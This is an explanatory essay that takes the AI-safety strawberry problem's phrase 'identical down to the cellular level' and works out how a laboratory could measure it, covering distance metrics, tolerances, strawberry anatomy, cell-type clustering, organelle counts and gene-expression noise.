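# Measuring whether two biological objects are identical at the cellular level

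## What does "identical at the cellular level" ask for?

Two biological objects are identical at the cellular level when they match in every feature that counts as cellular, even though their molecules differ. The phrase comes from the strawberry problem, a thought experiment in AI safety in which a machine must produce two strawberries that match down to their cells. People who discuss the problem mostly care about the machine. A separate question, which belongs to cell biology, statistics and the philosophy of similarity, is what a laboratory could measure to settle whether two strawberries meet this standard.

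### Where the phrase comes from

The problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Two of Yudkowsky's pieces from 2016 use strawberries as examples without the cellular condition. *Goal-concept identification* considers how to convey to a machine that it should fetch a strawberry and not a plastic fake. In *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of a webcam, which a person could do by buying one at a supermarket. The cellular condition had appeared by February 2018, in a conversation with the podcast host Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). There the task is "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." Yudkowsky chose it because a machine would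 have to invent its own biotechnology to do it, and because it is clearly physically possible.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained in 2022 what each part of the task is for. In his version, the AI puts the two strawberries on a plate and then does nothing else. Stopping there would suggest that the AI accepts limits, and making the strawberries would show that people can direct it. The cellular condition is there to make the task so hard that only a very capable system could do it.

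So the phrase was first used to set how hard the task should be. If only outward appearance had to match, a patient shopper might find a suitable pair. If every molecule had to match, the task might no longer be clearly possible. Neither statement lists the cellular features that must match or gives a figure for how close the match must be. Yudkowsky and Soares may not have needed these details for their purpose, but anyone judging a finished attempt would need both.

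A commenter in an online forum thread made this complaint more bluntly, writing that identity at the cellular level is not a scientifically grounded concept. The commenter added that the task corresponds to nothing people actually want, and that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms for a strawberry have to come from somewhere. Someone replied that the task is about as hard as the things one would most want a powerful AI to do, and that the limit on side effects would be workable if people stocked a room, or a football stadium, with supplies and the AI left the rest of the world alone. The reply did not address the objection to the concept itself.

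The commenter had proposed a different test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. The defender thought this too easy, partly because people can readily oversee and verify coffee-making. That is reasonable, but without a criterion, the strawberry test has no result to verify. Still, the objection shows only that nobody in the thread had grounded the concept, not that nobody could.

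### Copying a strawberry or making a pair

Soares's short description of the problem mentions both placing two identical strawberries on a plate and duplicating a strawberry, which are different tasks. On the copying reading, the machine receives a strawberry (the original) and has to make another (the copy) that matches it. On the matched-pair reading, the machine receives no original and may make any two strawberries that match each other.

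Making a pair of identical strawberries is easier than copying an existing one. A copier has to reproduce whatever original it is given, even a garden strawberry with a bruise and a slug hole, while a pair-maker can choose one design and only has to produce it twice. Anyone who can copy can also make a pair by copying the same original twice, but a factory that makes one kind of strawberry very consistently may be unable to copy the garden strawberry. Copying also requires a full reading of the original's cells before it softens or rots, whereas a pair-maker needs to read strawberries only to check the finished work.

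In another forum thread, one participant sketched a plan that shows how useful this freedom is. Researchers would start with genetically identical fertilised strawberry ovules (the parts of the flower that become seeds). Some plants produce several embryos in one seed; failing that, researchers could cross two parents that each carry matching copies of every gene, which makes all their offspring genetically alike. They would next learn to grow the ovules into fruit away from any plant, building on existing work with tomatoes. Then they would reduce the genome to the minimum that still makes a strawberry and tailor it to surroundings in which almost nothing varies: darkness, microgravity, constant temperature and an external supply of the growth hormone auxin. The cells might also be made unable to divide until light triggers them. After debugging this programmable strawberry until it grew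 the same way every time, the researchers would grow two. The participant guessed that this might take a thousand people a hundred years, most of it spent on small facts about one particular strawberry genome.

Another participant doubted that the plan could work, because growth is chaotic and small early differences become large later ones. The proposer largely agreed and added controls: light aimed at precise points to govern division, auxin in an inactive "caged" form for finer control of growth, and continual corrections to the size, shape and orientation of cells. This changes the plan substantially, because it now relies on steering each cell toward a target instead of growing the same thing twice and hoping the results match. Such steering is a good part of what a copier would have to do, though the pair-maker can still choose an easy target.

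A strawberry's flesh grows from the mother plant's flower, not from the ovules, so matching ovules would give matching seeds, but the flesh might still differ. Using cloned mother plants would fix this, and growers already clone strawberries by letting them put out runners. The tomato work is a weaker precedent than it seems, because a tomato's flesh is the ovary.

With these repairs, the difficulty of making a pair depends heavily on how simple an object can be and still count as a strawberry, so someone could cheat by making the simplest objects that qualify. Soares's argument needs the copying reading, because copying a strawberry at the cellular level is supposed to require a capable AI. Both readings need the same measurement, which compares two strawberries and determines whether they match.

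### Sameness, distance and tolerance

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "identical". Numerical identity means being the same thing. A strawberry bought this morning is still numerically the same strawberry tonight, even if it has gone soft. Qualitative identity means being alike. Two strawberries can at most be qualitatively identical, and even then they differ in location, so any usable claim that two objects are identical has to leave out some properties.

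Two biological objects are identical at the cellular level if they match, within stated tolerances, in every feature counted as cellular, even if their molecules differ. A feature is a measurable property of a cell or of the arrangement of cells, such as type, volume, position or neighbours.

A distance is a number for how far apart two objects are on the chosen features. Write d(A, B) for the distance between strawberries A and B. Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for a distance that obeys these axioms:

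- d(A, B) is never negative.
- d(A, B) is zero when A and B are the same, and only then.
- d(A, B) equals d(B, A), so it makes no difference which strawberry comes first.
- d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). This is the triangle inequality: a detour through B never makes the trip shorter.

A metric can be zero only between an object and itself. Two strawberries with matching cells but different molecules should be at distance zero, even though they are different objects. A distance that allows this is called a pseudometric, and comparing strawberries at the cellular but not the molecular level requires one. Strictly, it is a metric only on descriptions of the strawberries (lists of cellular features).

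A test can't require a distance of exactly zero for a quantity like volume, because measurement error alone could make two equal volumes appear different. A tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match. A cutoff is the point on a scale at which the verdict changes from "identical" to "not identical". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell in the copy matches its counterpart if their volumes differ by no more than 5 percent, and that the copy passes if at least 99 percent of its cells match. The 5 percent is a tolerance, and the 99 percent is a cutoff. If the rule uses one overall distance instead, the tolerance on that distance is also the cutoff.

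If A is strictly identical to B, and B to C, then A is identical to C, but this doesn't always hold for matching within a tolerance. Suppose three cells have volumes of 100, 104 and 108 units, and the tolerance is 5. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 8, so they don't match. By the triangle inequality, the first and last of three cells matched this way can differ by at most twice the tolerance, but the difference can keep growing as the chain gets longer. When copies are made from other copies, comparing each one with the original rather than with the previous copy catches this drift.

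### From outward shape to quantum state

"Cellular" picks out one level of description among several. Each finer level pins down more of the strawberry and leaves less free to vary.

| Level | What has to match | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Outward shape | Size, outline and surface | Everything inside; a good wax model would pass |
| Tissue | The extent and position of each tissue, such as skin, flesh and veins | The number, sizes and arrangement of cells within a tissue |
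| Cell | The cells and how they fit together | The contents of each cell |
| Organelle | The compartments inside each cell, such as the nucleus and the mitochondria | The particular molecules that make up each compartment |
| Molecule | The kind and position of every molecule | Fine motion and the states of electrons |
| Quantum state | The complete physical state | Nothing but location |

Yudkowsky's phrase "down to the cellular" requires outward shape, tissues and cells to match, while "not molecular" allows molecules and quantum state to differ. Organelles fall between these levels, and his wording doesn't settle whether they must match. If every cell in a copy had the right size and position but half as many mitochondria as the original, one careful reader could pass the copy and another could fail it.

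The levels also depend on one another. A cell is made of molecules, and if enough of them were wrong, it would no longer be the same kind of cell. So two objects can be identical at the cellular level while their molecules differ, but there must be limits on which molecules differ and by how much.

The quantum criterion at the bottom of the table would make the copying task impossible, not just hard. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a machine that perfectly copies an arbitrary unknown state. The theorem still allows making a pair by preparing one known state twice.

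Even the finest description would not make the coarser ones unnecessary. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* discusses how to pick out a glider, a small travelling pattern, in a simulated grid that evolves by simple rules, and suggests that the same approach would apply to identifying "strawberry" within a model of quantum field theory. Such a method is needed because a complete physical model doesn't label which parts of it are strawberries, and presumably it doesn't mark the edges of their cells either.

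### The strawberry itself

The part of a strawberry that people eat is the receptacle, a swollen piece of the flower's base. The "seeds" on its surface are the true fruits, called achenes, and each is a seed in its own shell. *Test your strawberry anatomy skills, Part 2*, from the Cal Poly Strawberry Center, says a medium-sized strawberry has about 200 achenes. The pith, at the centre of the receptacle, is spongy and varies in size between varieties. Pale strands of vascular tissue, which carries water and nutrients, run from the pith to the achenes. The cortex, a layer of firmer flesh, surrounds the pith and is covered by a thin skin called the epidermis. The green cap is the calyx, made of small leaf-like sepals. Anyone writing a criterion for identical strawberries has to decide whether to include the cap and achenes or only the receptacle.

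Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, counted the cells in the receptacles of three greenhouse-grown cultivars after separating the tissue with enzymes. Mature fruit averaged 0.72 million cells in 'Tillikum' (3.8 grams), 1.96 million in 'Tristar' (11.5 grams) and 2.94 million in 'Selva' (15.6 grams). Mean cell volume was close to 6 million cubic micrometres in all three, the volume of a sphere about 225 micrometres across. Even with cells this large, recording a volume and three position coordinates for each cell in one 'Tristar' fruit would take almost eight million numbers.

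Cheng and Breen calculated the mean cell volume by dividing the volume of the tissue by the number of cells. Setting a tolerance on the volume of individual cells would require knowing how much cells vary in volume, which the mean doesn't show.

Their growth measurements also show that a criterion must specify when the objects are measured. Cells divided rapidly for ten days after the flower opened and had stopped dividing by the fifteenth day. Mean cell volume then rose steadily for about ten days, and it increased twelvefold over the whole period since flowering. During the steady rise, it increased by up to about half a million cubic micrometres a day, or roughly 9 percent of the final volume. Two strawberries that follow the same course of growth but are picked one day apart in age could therefore differ in mean cell volume by more than a 5 percent tolerance allows.

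The enzymes that make counting possible also separate the cells. This preserves the number of cells but not their positions or which cells were neighbours, so a beaker of separated cells has the same count as the strawberry it came from.

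## Which facts about the cells and their arrangement count?

Eight features describe a strawberry's cells from the outside. For each feature, the table gives a way to write it as a number and an error that a copy could have if the criterion left that feature out.

| Feature | How to write it | What a copy could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A count of cells | Reach the right size with half the cells, each twice as large |
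| Type | A label for each cell, or a census of the labels | Have extra flesh cells where the veins should be |
| Volume | Cubic micrometres | Have the right total volume, but with some cells huge and others tiny |
| Shape | The lengths of three axes | Have round cells in place of long ones |
| Orientation | The angles of the longest axis | Have long cells lying across a vein instead of along it |
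| Position | Three coordinates for the cell's centre | Have the right cells in the wrong places |
| Neighbours | A list of the cells it touches | Have gaps between cells that should touch |
| Area of contact | Square micrometres for each touching pair | Have cells meeting at a corner that should share a broad wall |

Cell number and cell volume need separate entries because a strawberry grows by both cell division and cell expansion, and different amounts of each can produce fruit of the same size.

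Shape is harder to put into numbers. One measure is sphericity, the ratio of the surface area of a sphere with the cell's volume to the surface area of the cell. It is 1 for a sphere and about 0.81 for a cube, but a flat cell and a long one can have the same value. Fitting an ellipsoid (a stretched or squashed sphere) to the cell and recording its three axes distinguishes flat cells from long ones, although it smooths away corners and lobes. The longest axis also gives the cell's orientation. This axis could point almost anywhere in a nearly round cell, so a test should ignore the orientation of such cells.

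Cell positions can be compared only in a frame that both strawberries share. A line from the cap to the tip gives one axis, but a strawberry is roughly round about that line, so the analyst has to rotate one fruit until it best fits the other. The rule should allow rotation but not reflection, because a mirror-image copy would preserve every volume, contact and distance between cells while its spirals of achenes wound the wrong way.

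Cell positions nearly determine which cells touch, but a small error in position can remove a contact. Suppose two round cells, each 225 micrometres across, touch in the original. If one of them sits 5 micrometres further away in the copy, its position is off by only about 2 percent of its width, but the cells no longer touch. Contacts matter in a living plant because its cells pass water and signals through the walls they share. *Why “Where” Matters as Much as “How Much”*, a review from December 2025, describes a cell's place relative to its neighbours and tissue boundaries as often decisive for working out mechanisms. The contact graph (a network linking the cells that touch) can miss changes in position. If someone gently squashes a strawberry, most of its cells move but keep their neighbours, so the graph barely changes.

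In principle, a map of every cell's surface in a shared coordinate frame would supply every feature in the table except type. The features should still have separate tolerances, because an error that barely changes a cell's volume can eliminate its contact with a neighboring cell.

### How a cell gets its type

Biologists have to assign types to cells. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) recounts that they historically sorted cells by form, physiology or location. These criteria work well for the large divisions of a strawberry. Skin, cortex, pith and veins look different and sit in different places, and the vein cells have a recognisable function, carrying water and sugar.

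Another approach is to trace a cell's lineage, its line of descent from earlier cells. *Cell identity specification in plants* attributes a cell's identity to both its position and its history, with some chance involved. Morozova and Shubin (2012), in *The Geometry of Morphogenesis and the Morphogenetic Field Concept*, propose a speculative formalism for growing embryos that describes a cell by a grid of numbers for the sugars on its surface and by its position relative to the fertilised egg. They suggest specifying that position by the cell's ancestry, as a lineage and a generation number.

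If cell type were defined by lineage, a copy could fail the strawberry test only because of how it was made. Suppose a machine builds the copy by setting finished cells in place. Each cell might look and behave just like its counterpart in the original, but none would have the right ancestors, so the whole copy would fail. A criterion for comparing two finished objects should therefore define type by what a cell is like now.

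Most recent work assigns cell types from RNA. For example, in *Development of a single-cell atlas for woodland strawberry (Fragaria vesca) leaves*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022) cut up seedling leaves and digested the cell walls with enzymes for four hours. They caught the loose cells in droplets, where each cell's RNA received its own tag. This produced transcriptomes (counts of RNA copies for each gene) for 15,039 cells from healthy leaves, with an average of 3,344 active genes per cell. Software grouped similar cells into 12 clusters using the 2,000 genes that varied most between cells. The team then named the clusters by their marker genes, which are much more active in one cell type than in others. No marker list existed for strawberry leaves, so they used one from *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant biologists study as a model. For example, genes for harvesting light marked the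 mesophyll, the leaf's main photosynthetic tissue.

Bai and colleagues count 12 cell types, but three of these clusters are mesophyll and one, rich in heat-shock proteins, matched no known type. The same healthy cells fell into nine types when the team pooled them with cells from infected leaves, and into eight clusters when it pooled them with *Arabidopsis* cells, so the count depends on which other cells are in the analysis. The team checked its labels by cutting out four tissues with a laser and confirming that the expected genes were active in each. This supports the broad divisions, but not the split of the mesophyll into three.

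Markers can also mislead. *To the proteome and beyond* warns that single-cell data contain many zeros, so a marker can seem absent from a cell that expresses it. The review also calls the need for vetted marker lists a major issue in plant biology.

There is less data on the fruit. *Application prospect of single-cell and spatial transcriptomics in horticultural plants* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists 174 plant studies published by the end of June 2025, and the only one on strawberry is the leaf atlas. No single-cell or single-nucleus atlas of the fruit seems to have appeared since. *Strawberry atlas* (Odagiri, Thagun and colleagues, 2026) covers 233 samples of woodland strawberry, some of them from early and late fruit, but each sample blends the RNA of many cells, so it gives an average for a tissue and can't provide a census. *An eFP browser for visualizing strawberry fruit and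 flower transcriptomes* (Hawkins, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) divides the fruit more finely, splitting the receptacle into cortex and pith, and each achene into its outer wall, its embryo, and the seed coat together with the embryo's food store. Those five parts are a reasonable start for a list of cell types, though they don't separate the skin or the veins.

### Two analysts, two censuses

The number of clusters a program produces depends partly on the analyst's settings. In the most common programs, the analyst sets a number called the resolution, and raising it produces more clusters. *Optimization of clustering parameters for single-cell RNA analysis using intrinsic goodness metrics* describes how a low resolution can group cells in distinct biological states together, while a high one can separate cells whose differences have no biological importance.

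The resolution setting can decide whether a copy passes. In a hypothetical example, the original and the copy each have 600 cortex cells and 400 pith cells. An analyst working at low resolution finds these two types and reports that the censuses match. A second analyst uses a higher resolution, which splits the cortex into types A and B. The original has 400 of A and 200 of B, while the copy has 200 of A and 400 of B, so the second analyst reports a mismatch, even though both analysts counted correctly.

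In this example the fine clusters are subdivisions of the coarse ones, so any copy that matches exactly on the fine census also matches on the coarse one. A copy can still match on the coarse census and fail on the fine one, because merging clusters can hide a difference. Real programs often produce clusters that don't nest this way, and then each analyst may pass a copy that the other fails.

Programs can disagree on the number of clusters even when they use the same resolution. In *Reproducible quantum clustering for single-cell transcriptome atlases* (2026), one method split cells from the optic nerve into 21 clusters at a setting where other methods found 14 to 16. In *scCluBench* (2025), a comparison of programs, one program found 12 clusters in mouse limb muscle, where the reference labels have six types, but only two in part of the human inner ear, where they have five. The reference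 labels aren't always the better guide. In *Uncovering Cellular Resolution in scRNAseq via Unbiased Cell and Gene Network Analysis* (2026), clustering separated three kinds of monocyte, a white blood cell, that shared a single standard label.

An analyst can avoid some of this by pooling the cells of both strawberries and clustering them together, so that the original and the copy at least share the same categories. The criterion can also name the program and its settings. Analysts would then agree, but this wouldn't explain why those settings are the right ones.

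Cellstates, a program described in *Identifying cell states in single-cell RNA-seq data at statistically maximal resolution*, has a better basis for its choice, because it looks for the finest grouping that the data can statistically support. The developers ran it five times on each of 29 datasets and compared the best grouping with the other four. Of the agreement scores, 88 percent were above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the finest grouping that the data can support depends on how noisy they are. Data from a more sensitive instrument might support more groups in the same strawberry, so a copy that passes now could fail once instruments improve.

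### Are cell types really there?

These disagreements are more troubling because biologists don't agree that there is one true list of cell types for the programs to approximate. *The evolving definition of plant cell type* looks at 35 single-cell studies of flowering plants, none of which defines "cell type" precisely. Most in effect treat a type as a cluster that someone has matched to a kind of cell already known from the microscope. If that is right, settling the list of types mostly requires finding better markers.

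According to the same review, this approach confuses cell type, a lasting category, with cell state, a cell's passing condition. The leaf atlas probably contains an example. One mesophyll cluster made up 13 percent of the cells in healthy leaves, but only 3.5 percent in leaves sampled 12 hours after infection with grey mould. A leaf is unlikely to lose that much tissue in half a day. More likely, infected cells changed state and were assigned to a different cluster, or fewer of them survived the enzymes. The heat-shock cluster could also be a state, since plant cells make heat-shock proteins under stress. If a census counts states as types, its results for the same strawberry may not match from one day to the next.

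A less strict position is that the number of cell types depends on what the classification is for. The review cites *Arabidopsis* root data in which one team had recognised 19 clusters. Another team, studying how functions are divided among duplicated genes, split the same data into 36. On this view, both numbers can be right.

The most sceptical biologists reject fixed types altogether. Doyle compares the dispute to the long argument over what a species is, and notes that the variation between cells is often more continuous than discrete. A type would then be a region of a continuum with no sharp edge, like orange in the spectrum. *Transcriptomic profile of embryoid bodies under hypoxia at single cell level*, a 2026 study of cells at an early stage of development, gives this view some support. Only 10.2 percent of the cells stood clearly apart, and the rest formed a diffuse mass in which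 some boundaries stayed unclear even at very low resolution. But one would expect gradual change most in immature cells, and a ripe strawberry, whose cells stopped dividing long ago, may have clearer boundaries between types.

Gradients and groups can also coexist. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals expression gradients in developing wheat inflorescences at cellular resolution* maps 200 genes across 50,000 cells of the wheat flower spike and reports both gradients of gene activity and 18 distinct domains found by clustering.

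If the continuum view is right, a tiny change in the RNA of a cell near a boundary can change the cell's type, and therefore the census. A test could instead compare each cell's position on the continuum. But the axes of that continuum are amounts of RNA, so the criterion would then depend on molecules, which it is supposed to leave out.

A short list of anatomical cell types avoids most of the trouble. *Investigation of Brassica and its relative genomes in the post-genomics era* lists between five and ten major types for each *Arabidopsis* organ studied, including seven for the leaf. A similarly short list for the strawberry would miss fine distinctions within the cortex, but the cells' positions, shapes and contacts would capture some of them.

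### Dead cells, gaps and microbes

Water moves through a strawberry in the xylem, whose conducting cells die as they mature and leave hollow tubes of cell wall. Methods that rely on RNA miss these tubes, and Bai and colleagues removed dead cells from their data before clustering. If the criterion excludes dead cells, a copy with blocked or missing tubes could count as identical. Including them means counting empty walled compartments as cells and assigning their types by shape and wall instead of RNA.

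Living plant cells have walls too, and these affect how firm a strawberry is. *Loss-of-function mutations in the fruit softening gene POLYGALACTURONASE1 doubled fruit firmness* (Jiménez, Bjornson and colleagues, 2025) describes strawberries that lack a working gene for an enzyme that breaks down pectin, which helps hold plant cells together. Such a fruit might match an ordinary one in all eight features and still be twice as firm. Adding wall thickness to the list might not reveal the difference, since the change is in the wall's chemistry. Adding wall stiffness probably would, without requiring a list of molecules, but the criterion would then cover mechanical properties as well as geometry.

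If the criterion uses exact surfaces, it doesn't need to record air spaces separately, because they are the space left between the cells and walls. If it uses ellipsoids, it has to record the gaps separately or accept a copy that is too dense or too spongy. Exact surfaces don't show whether a gap holds air or liquid, so a criterion that ignores the fluid between cells would accept a waterlogged copy. The criterion can include how much liquid each gap holds and still stay "cellular but not molecular", as long as it leaves out the sugars and acids dissolved in the liquid.

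Microbes are the hardest case. Bacteria, yeasts and moulds are cells, so Yudkowsky's phrase includes them if read literally. A bacterium is about a micrometre long, so microbes could add a lot to the cell count and almost nothing to the volume. They also multiply, so the original could stop matching its own record within hours. Excluding them would let a sterile copy pass, which seems harmless unless the original is mouldy. In the leaf experiment, threads of grey mould had broken through the surface within 12 hours. A compromise would be to record which microbes live in each region, and roughly how many, without matching them one by one.

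Excluding microbes also requires a rule for which cells belong to the strawberry. Counting only cells with the mother plant's genome would exclude the bacteria, but it would also exclude the embryo inside each achene, which is a new plant with its own combination of genes. Counting cells of the mother plant or its seeds would keep the embryos.

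## How much of a cell's interior counts?

Two strawberries could match in all eight outward features and in the type of every cell, and still have cells with quite different interiors. Yudkowsky's phrase excludes molecules, but this leaves unclear how much of the interior counts, because everything inside a cell consists of molecules. A criterion has to separate the arrangements of molecules that belong to the cell from the molecules it happens to contain at the time.

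It helps to measure how much a property varies between cells that have the same genes and do the same job, and how fast it changes within one cell. If a property differs between neighbouring flesh cells, and has changed in both by evening, it would be strange to fail a copy for not matching it.

### DNA content and sequence

Ploidy, the number of complete chromosome sets in a cell, is the easiest property of the interior to accept as belonging to the cellular level. Plant cells often copy their DNA without dividing, so cells with the same genes can hold very different amounts of it. Cells in the skin of an *Arabidopsis* leaf have between 2 and 64 times the DNA of a single chromosome set, a range that Schultheiß Araújo, Pietsch and colleagues (2017) used in *Stochastic gene expression in Arabidopsis thaliana*. Cells do not normally lose DNA gained this way. Extra DNA also enlarges the nucleus,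 so ploidy can be estimated with a microscope, and recording it takes only one number per cell.

A cell's DNA sequence is clearly a molecular fact, yet it hardly changes. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured this in woodland strawberry in *The architecture of intra-organism mutation rate variation in plants* (2019). They sequenced leaves and pieces of runner from one plant and the daughter plants along its runners. Leaf samples carried an average of 1.93 mutations and runner samples 4.75, in a genome of about 210 million letters. When the team counted each mutation only once, it found 0.67 new mutations per daughter plant. Most of the runner's mutations stayed in the runner. Of six that the team followed, only one reached the daughter plants, and all of them carried it.

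Single cells probably differ by more than this. Each sample pooled the DNA of a leaf or a length of runner, so a mutation in just a few cells would have gone unnoticed. Clones also diverge genetically as they age, steadily enough that *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species* uses the number of mutations to estimate a clone's age. Mutations accumulate much faster in laboratory culture, so a copy grown in a dish will probably have more of them than one grown on a runner. Rice seedlings that Wang and colleagues regrew from cultured tissue had about 47 times as many mutations as they found among the shoots of an ordinary rice plant.

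The cells of the original don't all have the same sequence, so requiring identical sequences in every pair of matched cells would be too strict. Requiring the same genome, give or take a few scattered mutations, seems reasonable.

### Organelles and dissolved molecules

Most of a mature plant cell is vacuole, a bag of watery sap. In an *Arabidopsis* leaf, vacuoles take up about 84 percent of the cell volume, chloroplasts about 10 percent and nuclei only 0.2 percent. If two cells have the same volume, their vacuoles therefore almost certainly do too, at least when the cells are healthy and of the same type.

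Chloroplasts (the green compartments that capture light) are few enough to count. BioNumbers' *Number of chloroplasts per mesophyll cell*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives about 100 for *Arabidopsis*. If a cell with 200 chloroplasts divides and each goes to either daughter at random, one daughter could easily get 107 and the other 93. Real cells adjust the number as they grow, so the true spread may be smaller or larger, but a criterion requiring exactly 100 would be hard to defend. Requiring matching positions would be even harder to defend, because chloroplasts move when the light changes.

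Mitochondria, which supply the cell with usable energy, pose a different counting problem. A plant cell has hundreds, and they keep dividing and fusing, as Fuchs, Rugen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Single organelle function and organization as estimated from Arabidopsis mitochondrial proteomics*. When two fuse, the count falls by one although the cell has lost nothing. Comparing total mitochondrial volume avoids this problem. By that measure, a copy with half the original's mitochondrial volume in every cell would fail, but one with 310 mitochondria per cell instead of 300 could pass.

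A cell also contains small dissolved molecules such as sugars, acids and pigments. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the total concentration of small molecules is about 300 millimolar, according to BioNumbers. At that concentration, an average strawberry flesh cell would hold about a million billion of them. The mixture can also change quickly. In *Estimating the number of protein molecules in a plant cell*, Heinemann, Künzler and colleagues (2020) studied *Arabidopsis* in drought and calculated that a leaf cell doubles its free amino acids just by breaking down half of its Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide.

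If the criterion leaves out dissolved molecules altogether, though, a white copy of a strawberry could pass, because the red comes from pigments in the vacuoles. Dissolved molecules also keep the cell firm by drawing water into it. The criterion can cover both effects without listing chemicals if it includes surface colour and the overall concentration of the sap. A copy that had no taste might still pass, which is odd, but "not molecular" does seem to allow it.

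### Gene expression noise

Heinemann and colleagues estimate that an average *Arabidopsis* mesophyll cell contains 25 billion protein molecules, 80 percent of them in its chloroplasts. This total is not fixed, since the leaf breaks down more than 40 percent of its protein in severe drought. Cells also replace individual protein molecules in ordinary conditions. Schultheiß Araújo and colleagues followed a fluorescent protein in living leaves and found that about 9 percent of it decayed per hour, a half-life of 7.7 hours. By the next day, most of the molecules of that protein would be new.

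Replacing molecules matters because equivalent cells don't all keep the same number of them. It is hard to tell how much of this variation is chance. *Stochasticity in plant cellular growth and patterning* points out that an experiment on chance ideally compares two identical systems, but that it is hard to be sure they are identical.

In *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, Elowitz and colleagues (2002) compared the expression of two genes inside the same cell. They gave *E. coli* genes for a cyan and a yellow fluorescent protein, with identical control sequences. They placed the genes at equal distances on either side of the point where the bacterium starts copying its chromosome, so that both would be copied at about the same time. Anything that affects the whole cell, such as a shortage of the machinery for making proteins, should dim both colours together. If a cell is bright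 in cyan and dim in yellow, chance events at the individual genes must be responsible.

Variation that both colours share is called extrinsic noise, and variation between the colours is intrinsic noise. Each is a standard deviation divided by the mean, and they combine like the sides of a right triangle:

total² = intrinsic² + extrinsic²

Elowitz and colleagues measured 5.5 percent intrinsic noise and 5.4 percent extrinsic noise in a strongly expressed gene, for a total of 7.7 percent. They then moved the genes into ordinary strains, where a natural repressor cut protein output to between 3 and 6 percent of its former level. Both kinds of noise rose about fivefold. When they disabled the repressor with a chemical, output recovered and the noise fell again. Swain, Elowitz and Siggia's companion paper, *Intrinsic and extrinsic contributions to stochasticity in gene expression* (2002), gives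 the theory behind separating the two kinds of noise.

Schultheiß Araújo and colleagues repeated the two-colour test in *Arabidopsis*. Their figures in the table are medians over several plants or leaves.

| Cells | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, strongly expressed gene | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| *E. coli*, repressed gene (noisiest strain) | 25% | 33% |
| Young leaf, skin cells | 16% | 34% |
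| Mature leaf, skin cells | 11% | 27% |
| Stomata (the leaf's pores) | 13% | 17% |
| Seedling stem, skin cells | 16% | 53% |

The plant figures are probably low for genes in general, because the team chose strong, constantly active control sequences, which tend to give the least intrinsic noise. None of the cells came from a strawberry, but it would be surprising if strawberry cells lacked a kind of variation that appears in both bacteria and leaves.

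Elowitz and colleagues imagine cells that match in their genes and in the amounts and states of all their components. Protein production would still differ between these cells because of intrinsic noise, the element of chance in which reactions happen and in what order. So even if a machine put every molecule of a strawberry in the right place, the copy and the original would immediately begin to differ in their molecules.

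### Two cells with about 100 copies each

Suppose molecules of some protein appear at a steady average rate, each lasts a random time, and none affects the others. The number in a cell then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10.

For two equivalent cells, one in the original and one in the copy, the variance of the difference between their counts is the sum of their variances, 100 + 100 = 200, so the standard deviation is about 14. A cell with 93 copies and a counterpart with 107 are therefore typical of a good match. The chance that the two counts are equal is only about 2.8 percent. In a strawberry with 1.96 million cells, like Cheng and Breen's 'Tristar' fruit, the chance that every pair has equal counts of just this one protein is a decimal with about three million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

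Poisson variation is proportionally smaller for more abundant molecules. Heinemann and colleagues estimate that a mesophyll cell contains 400 million Rubisco complexes. Poisson variation would make two such cells differ by about 28,000 complexes, or 0.007 percent. An exact match still can't be expected, but a tolerance of 1 percent would easily cover this variation, though not extrinsic noise of 27 percent.

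Most proteins are noisier than the Poisson calculation suggests, because a cell makes them from RNA, which may be scarce. In a model that Schultheiß Araújo and colleagues use, the rates for one gene give an average of 2 RNA copies and 1,000 protein copies per cell, and the RNA has a half-life of about 37 minutes. Only the protein's decay rate comes from measurement, and the other values are illustrative. Each RNA copy yields about 40 proteins before it decays, so one RNA copy more or less makes a large difference. The standard deviation of the protein count is about 20 percent of the mean, compared with 3 percent for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Two equivalent cells would typically differ by about 275 protein molecules rather than 45.

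So exact counts can't be cellular features. If they were, almost no cell would match its equivalent neighbour, or itself a few hours later, and nothing would count as identical at the cellular level.

### Averages and switches

A cell's average count over time is a better candidate. The two cells in the Poisson example have different counts at any moment but the same mean, which one could estimate from many readings. With 100 independent readings of each cell, the typical difference between their averages falls from 14 to 1.4. But the readings have to be far enough apart for most of the molecules to have turned over, which takes roughly a day for a protein with a half-life of 7.7 hours. At that rate, 100 readings would take about 100 days, longer than a strawberry keeps.

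Averaging over 100 equivalent neighbours at one moment is more practical, and works best if the neighbours vary independently. Schultheiß Araújo and colleagues found a weak correlation in extrinsic noise between adjacent cells in young leaves (0.34, where 1 would be perfect) and practically none in mature leaves (0.02). If ripe fruit resembles mature leaves in this way, a patch of flesh could supply the readings that a single cell can't. The average would describe only the patch, so a copy could pass even if its individual cells were persistently too high or too low, as long as those errors cancelled out.

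The other candidate is whether a gene is on or off. Sea squirt embryos offer a good test because their left and right halves mirror each other, so each cell on one side has an equivalent on the other. Sladitschek, Fiuza and colleagues (2020), in *MorphoSeq*, measured the RNA of 128 such pairs. Marker genes were sometimes active in the wrong cells, but at about a tenth of their level in the right ones, and for one marker a fiftieth. A cutoff between the two levels would rarely misclassify a cell. The levels themselves agreed less well. In about half of the pairs, marker genes matched as closely as genes that every cell uses all the time. Early sea squirt embryos develop with unusual regularity, though, so this may be close to the best case.

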